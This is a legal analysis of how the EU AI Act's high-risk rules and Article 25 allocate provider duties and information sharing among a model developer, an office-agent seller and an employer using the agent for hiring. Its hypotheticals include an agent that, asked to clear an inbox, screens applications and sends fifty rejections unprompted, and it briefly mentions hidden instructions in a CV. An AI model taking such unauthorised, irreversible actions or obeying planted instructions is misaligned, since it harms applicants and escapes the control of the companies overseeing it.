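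The draft guidelines may still change. The consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted them by early December. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adoption. The guidelines will not bind the courts even once they are final.

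The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 and plans another set on substantial modification. It announced in December 2025 that it would develop the Article 25 guidelines during 2026 (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*, 2025), but it does not appear to have adopted these either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI agents in November as a possible subject for its advice, which suggests that the Forum's work on agents has barely begun.

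### Running the example both ways

If the Commission adopts the draft unchanged, whether P or E is the high-risk provider will depend largely on what P tells its customers.

| What P's materials say about its agent | What E does with it | High-risk provider |
|---|---|---|
| It ranks job applicants | Follows the instructions | P |
| It handles any office task, with no exclusions | Ranks applicants | P |
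| The terms exclude hiring, but a sales video shows it | Ranks applicants | P |
| All materials clearly exclude hiring and other high-risk uses | Ranks applicants | E |
| All materials clearly exclude hiring and other high-risk uses | Only books interviews | Nobody |
| It ranks job applicants | Adds video analysis that P never assessed | E |

E can remain a deployer if P is the provider. If E is the provider, it has to put the agent through a conformity assessment and write technical documentation for software that it did not write and may not be able to inspect.

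The second row will probably cause the most disputes. If P never classified its agent as high-risk, it may argue that E took a system which "has not been classified as high-risk" and repurposed it for hiring. E can answer that the agent's purpose already included hiring, so E modified nothing. E has the better argument under the draft, since P should not benefit from its own failure to classify the agent. But E would still be using a high-risk system that nobody has assessed, perhaps with no instructions for screening applicants.

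The draft also gives P a strong incentive to exclude high-risk uses. Annex III covers eight areas, from education to border control, and an agent sold without exclusions could count as high-risk in several of them at once. P could hardly test a general office agent for all of those uses. Most sellers will probably prefer to exclude them and give up some customers. The duties would then pass to any customers who use the agent for an excluded purpose anyway, who are often the companies least able to perform them.

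### When nobody decides on the high-risk use

Article 25(1)(c) works best when a company deliberately decides to use a system for a new purpose. Schnurr tests it on situations where no one clearly makes that decision.

Schnurr considers a company that licenses a general assistant for all its employees. Its recruiters rank candidates by hand but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. The same doubt arises when university teachers have an assistant write sample solutions and then mark students' answers against them by hand. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn a great many deployers into providers.

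If P sold its agent without exclusions, the draft largely removes the problem for E, because P is already the provider. If P excluded hiring, the draft helps E only by distinguishing between kinds of output. General background information can count as preparation for a human assessment, but a specific recommendation or evaluation cannot, so a list of each candidate's degrees is safer than a score. It remains unclear under the draft when the habits of a few recruiters count as a change of purpose by E.

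It would be reasonable to require a decision attributable to E, such as a manager's instruction, a shared prompt for screening applicants, or a practice that management knows about and relies on. A recruiter who breaks company rules by once asking for a ranking has misused the agent, and E should not have to complete a conformity assessment as a result. The drawback is that E would benefit from not finding out what its recruiters do.

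Schnurr's next case is a hospital that connects four systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and system C uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds. A's vendor then recalibrates its system on a larger group of patients, under a change plan it had declared in advance. A becomes more accurate for elderly patients, and the update is probably not a substantial modification. But A's new scores may lie outside the range on which the vendors of B and C validated their systems, and C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

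The draft's rule on combined systems does not clearly cover this case, because it appears in the part on Annex III and medical devices come under Annex I. The rule would apply if E linked a CV reader from one vendor to P's ranking agent and a third company's scheduling software. The three would form one high-risk system if their combined outputs influenced who got the job. The draft does not settle who would be the provider of that system, but E is the most likely candidate because it chose the parts and put the combination into use. E would also control the software that coordinates the parts, which is where Hacker and Holweg want oversight to concentrate. If the vendor then changed how the CV reader records work experience, E would have to notice that P's agent had started to rank people differently.

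The hardest case is an agent that enters a high-risk area by itself. Suppose a manager at E asks P's agent to clear an inbox. The agent finds sixty job applications, compares them with the vacancy notice and sends fifty rejections. Nobody at P or E decided that it should screen applicants. In Schnurr's view, Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to a system whose effective purpose emerges from its own behaviour. The rules on substantial modification don't help either, because they compare a system with its conformity assessment, which an ordinary office agent has never had.

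The draft resolves the case only if P sold the agent for any office task. The agent's intended purpose then included hiring from the start, and P is the provider. If P properly excluded hiring, the linked actions served no *intended* high-risk purpose, and neither company appears to be a high-risk provider when the rejections go out. E could become one if it learns what happened and lets the agent continue.

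P might be able to prevent this by making the agent refuse to screen applicants. However, the Commission's passage on exclusions considers only how P describes and presents the agent, not whether the agent stays within the stated limits. If the final guidelines also required the agent to stay within them, P could not rely on an exclusion while its agent still performed the excluded task.

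## What do the companies behind an agent owe one another?

P's exclusion of hiring also affects how much help E can expect. If E has turned P's office agent into a hiring agent, it needs to know how M trained the model and how P tested the agent, neither of which it can find out on its own. The Act has three provisions for sharing this information. Article 53 requires model providers to document their models for companies that build on them. Article 25(2) requires the earlier provider of a system to help a company that takes over as its provider. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with its suppliers. Only Article 53 applies so far, because Article 25 belongs to the postponed high-risk rules.

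### Three duties to share information

Article 53(1)(b) requires M to give companies that integrate its model up-to-date information on what the model can and cannot do, so that they can meet their own obligations. Annex XII sets the minimum content. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) suggests using the Code of Practice's documentation form as a starting point. But the form covers all general-purpose models, including those not used in high-risk fields, so the provider of a hiring agent may need more information.

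E's right to this documentation is also doubtful, because P integrated the model and E only changed the agent's purpose. E could argue that it is now the provider of a system that contains M's model. M could reply that it has already given the documents to P.

Article 25(2) originally required the earlier provider to cooperate closely with the new one, supply the necessary information and give whatever technical access and other help the new provider could reasonably expect. The Omnibus kept that duty and spelled out part of it. According to the consolidated text from the AI Act Service Desk, the earlier provider must now, where relevant, supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. P would find it harder to satisfy this duty with promotional material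 alone. For example, if P knows that its agent becomes erratic after the first two hundred CVs, it must tell E.

This duty falls on the earlier provider of the *system*, so it does not apply to M. Hacker and Holweg report that negotiators removed model providers from the provision during the final talks on the Act. They think this makes compliance almost impossible for a new provider, because only the model's developer can account for the training data. In April 2026 they proposed extending Article 25(2) to providers of general-purpose models, but the Omnibus did not make that change.

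Legislators added the words "AI model" to Article 25(4), which originally listed AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. Under that paragraph, the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies something used or integrated in it must specify in writing what information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give. The addition probably mainly confirmed that this duty already covered models. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, had already read "components" as including models. The original exemption for open-source components also expressly excluded general-purpose models, which would have been unnecessary if models were not components.

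### Who can opt out

P can avoid Article 25(2) by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This opt-out only makes sense for repurposing. If P sold a hiring agent and E substantially modified it, the agent was high-risk from the start, so there was no change into a high-risk system for P to forbid.

For general agents, however, the opt-out may remove most of the duty. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, repurposing an agent usually makes E its provider only if P's materials consistently excluded hiring. That exclusion will normally also release P from having to help. P would owe help mainly if it had described a narrow purpose, such as booking meetings, without ruling out other uses.

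This is partly fair, because P never tested its agent for hiring and may have little of use to hand over, while E ignored a clear restriction and could have bought a different product. But E then has a provider's duties without knowing the agent as well as a provider would, and its only practical option is probably to stop using the agent for hiring.

The opt-out is also badly drafted. It removes the whole of "this paragraph", including the sentence that ends P's status as provider. Read literally, it would leave P a provider of E's hiring agent because P had forbidden the use of its system for hiring. The rest of the opt-out mentions only the duty to cooperate and hand over documents, so the drafters presumably meant to remove only that duty.

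Article 25(4) has no matching opt-out. Schnurr reads the duty as mandatory, so a supplier within its scope must cooperate but can negotiate how. The only exemption covers tools, services, processes and components, other than general-purpose models, that a third party offers to the public under a free and open-source licence. Volunteers who publish a program for reading CVs under such a licence therefore don't owe E this duty, but M would still owe it if it released its model the same way.

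This fits poorly with Article 53, which does not require the developer of a free, open model without systemic risk to document it for downstream companies. Under Article 25(4), the same developer would have to make a written agreement with every high-risk provider that uses the model, including companies that downloaded it without telling anyone.

Article 25(5) protects trade secrets in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3, but paragraph 3 deals with product manufacturers and contains no duty to share anything. The drafters probably meant paragraph 4. Recital 88 says that suppliers need not compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets, but recitals are not binding.

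### What E could ask of P and M

Schnurr proposes, as a basis for further discussion, categories of information that suppliers might share to help the provider of a high-risk system meet some of its duties. For the hiring agent, these categories might look like this.

| E's duty as provider | What E would need from P | What E would need from M |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | Risks P found in the agent, and its safeguards | Risks M found in the model, and how it tested for them |
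| Govern data | Any data P used to tune the agent | Type and quality of the training data, known gaps, results of bias checks |
| Ensure accuracy and security | How performance varies between tasks, and weaknesses in the agent's connections | What makes the model perform worse, and notice of updates |
| Keep logs | Records of the agent's actions held by P | Records of requests processed on M's servers |
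| Report and investigate incidents | Similar incidents at other customers | Incidents in other systems that use the model |

E would rely on Article 25(2) to get this from P, unless P had opted out. In that case, E could try Article 25(4), because P still supplies an AI system that E uses for a high-risk purpose. P would answer that this reading makes the opt-out pointless. P probably has the better argument, since Article 25(2) deals specifically with earlier providers, but neither paragraph settles which one prevails.

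E's claim against M depends on Article 25(4), which would only require M to provide what E needs to fulfil a specific obligation, within the generally acknowledged state of the art. Schnurr suggests that the more a supplier's input shapes the system's risks, the more the supplier should have to disclose. M would then owe E a good deal of information about how the model evaluates people, while the maker of a calendar tool would owe very little.

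M may still be unwilling to share details of its training data, or of weaknesses that attackers could exploit, with a customer's customer. Schnurr would let suppliers give the most sensitive information to an authority or a trusted third party instead. But Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this, because the supplier's duty is to the high-risk provider.

The more basic difficulty is that M has a contract with P but not with E. E may not know which model the agent uses, and M may not know that E exists.

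### Services the agent finds at run time

Suppose the agent checks a CV by looking up a former employer in an online business directory. The agent found the directory through a search engine, and neither P nor E chose it. The directory wrongly lists the employer as having closed in 2019, and the agent marks the applicant down for claiming to have worked there until 2022.

Read literally, Article 25(4) requires the directory's operator to make a written agreement with E, because the operator has supplied a service used in a high-risk system. Being free to use does not make the directory open source, so the exemption does not apply. However, the operator has seen only another visit to its website. Schnurr considers a written agreement infeasible when the connection arises only while the system is running, and leaves open whether Article 25(4) covers such services.

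Recital 88 offers a way to limit the duty, because it refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". If P had built the directory into its agent as a standard tool, P would have chosen it and could have asked the operator for terms. When the agent picks the directory by itself, no provider has incorporated it. Limiting the duty to inputs a provider has incorporated seems sensible, although it leaves E responsible for information from a company that owes E nothing.

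E therefore has to control the agent's side of the connection. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a provider's basic compliance task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Nobody can draw up that inventory in advance for an agent free to search the whole web. E could restrict the agent to approved sites, record every call and stop it from scoring applicants on unverified information. The agent would be less useful, but E would need no agreement with the directory. The paper also argues that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, so E may have to impose such controls anyway.

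### Asking every supplier or only the nearest one

Schnurr compares two ways of organising the exchange. In a bilateral arrangement, E obtains information separately from P, M and every other supplier. In a chain, E asks only P, and P collects what it needs from M. Article 25(4) seems to call for the bilateral version, since it mentions only agreements between the high-risk provider and its suppliers. But if P's agent used three models, two hosting services and ten tools, E would need sixteen agreements, including one with P, instead of the one it would need in a chain. E might also be unable to identify all the companies.

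Schnurr prefers the chain because it follows existing contracts, and because each company knows its own suppliers and notices when they change. Schnurr also proposes limiting Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider for the system in question. Suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their marketing or other circumstances showed that they knew of and accepted such a use. Without these limits, Schnurr warns, requirements meant for high-risk systems could spread through the wider market for digital services.

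That is a good argument for leaving out the directory, but a much weaker one for leaving out M, whose model produces most of the judgments. Under the proposal, E would lose its claim against M. P could pass on whatever M had told it, but Article 25(4) does not require M to tell P anything unless P is the high-risk provider. Schnurr acknowledges that the paragraph largely leaves out these exchanges further up the chain and asks for guidance on them. If P had also excluded hiring, E would have no company left to ask for information.

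The insertion of "AI model" would then matter mainly to companies that build high-risk systems on models they buy directly from the developer. Many other companies get their models through a cloud provider's catalogue, so their contract is with the cloud provider. Meyers and colleagues find it unclear whether the operators of such catalogues count as distributors, providers or suppliers under the Act. Even the direct buyers could lose out, because M could sell its model only through catalogues and owe no high-risk provider anything under Article 25(4). Microsoft, which supported or gave input to CERRE's series of papers, runs one of these catalogues. That is a reason to look closely at who would benefit from the limit, though it does not weaken the practical case for a chain.

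The limit would be easier to defend if suppliers also had to pass requests on, so that P had to ask M for what E needs and M had to answer P. E would still need only one contract, and the directory would stay outside. The AI Office can recommend voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers. These could include such a clause, but a small company has little power to make a large model developer accept it. Schnurr notes this imbalance and adds that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident.

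### Where the safeguards should sit

Even complete information does not stop an agent from doing damage. In the earlier example, P's agent sent fifty rejections while clearing an inbox. M could have trained the model to ask before taking steps it cannot undo. P could have required approval for bulk emails. E could have let the agent read the mailbox but not send from it. Commentators disagree about which of these companies the law should rely on most.

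In a talk, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, the non-profit The Future Society called for measures across the whole value chain but argued that model providers such as M bear particular responsibility because of their expertise and resources. Efficiency supports this view, because if M trains the model not to reveal sensitive training data, hundreds of companies do not each have to build their own filter. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses much the same example, and Oueslati also co-wrote an earlier report on agents for The Future Society.

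However, M trains one model for many products and cannot foresee all of them. Sending fifty emails is what a newsletter agent should do, and most customers would be annoyed if the model asked for permission each time. But in a personnel department, a model that never asked would be dangerous.

This is the appeal of Hacker and Holweg's view that oversight should shift towards the orchestration layer. This layer is the software that divides a job into tasks, assigns them to specialised agents, passes information between them and can pause for human approval. An agent that coordinates others can spread a mistake much further than a single agent can. Some attacks are also easier to address in this layer. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* points out that the attacks the Act lists for system providers to guard against, such as data poisoning, do not reflect threats specific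 to agents, such as hidden instructions in a document. Even if the model follows hidden instructions in a CV, P can limit what its agent does after reading it.

Hacker and Holweg see no urgent need for a new legal category of general-purpose agents. They note that most of the risk typically originates in the underlying model, so separate rules for agents could duplicate the model rules. Another problem is that the orchestration layer is part of the product and does not always belong to one company. M may supply the coordinating software, P may configure it, and E may connect it to another vendor's agent, so someone still has to decide which of them is responsible for the result.

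Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which knowledge, control and responsibility are so divided that no company sees the whole risk. They argue that disclosure from M to P is not enough if P and E lack the technical means to monitor or override the agent. The Act's obligations are even harder to apply to the makers of an agent's tools, because they are often neither model providers nor system providers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds that a supplier may keep a risk confidential or not know that it has created one, and that some risks appear only when several companies' technologies interact.

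This is a persuasive description of how agents fail, but it is less helpful to the fifty applicants, who need somebody to answer for their rejections. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest, as a first step, that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report under the Act. But they also report that the Office had only about 125 staff in late 2025 and struggled to compete for technical experts. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user mainly responsible, with the others sharing responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That is fairer than placing all responsibility on E, but an authority would have to work out each company's share after every incident.

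Meyers and colleagues would prefer the law to depend less on fixed roles. They argue for "value-chain neutrality", meaning that regulation should not favour one way of organising production over another unless a more important goal, such as accountability, justifies it. They accept that one company should take the lead before a product goes on sale, to avoid duplicate checks. After that, every company would have to ensure that it and all the others had the information needed to comply and resolve incidents.

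The strength of this approach is that it would cover companies and situations the Act misses. For example, if a model does not pose systemic risk, the Act does not require its developer and the companies that build on it to tell each other about serious incidents. The approach would also take account of E's role. Meyers and colleagues point out that deployers usually have more control over an agent's goals, surroundings and limits than over those of other AI systems.

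When every company is accountable, each can wait for another to act. Meyers and colleagues concede that the Act's rules on monitoring after sale do not specify what happens if a company withholds information, and they call for clearer enforcement and a way to settle disputes. Their compromise also assumes a clear difference between before and after sale. But P keeps updating its agent, and each update returns the agent to the stage at which they argue one company should be in charge.
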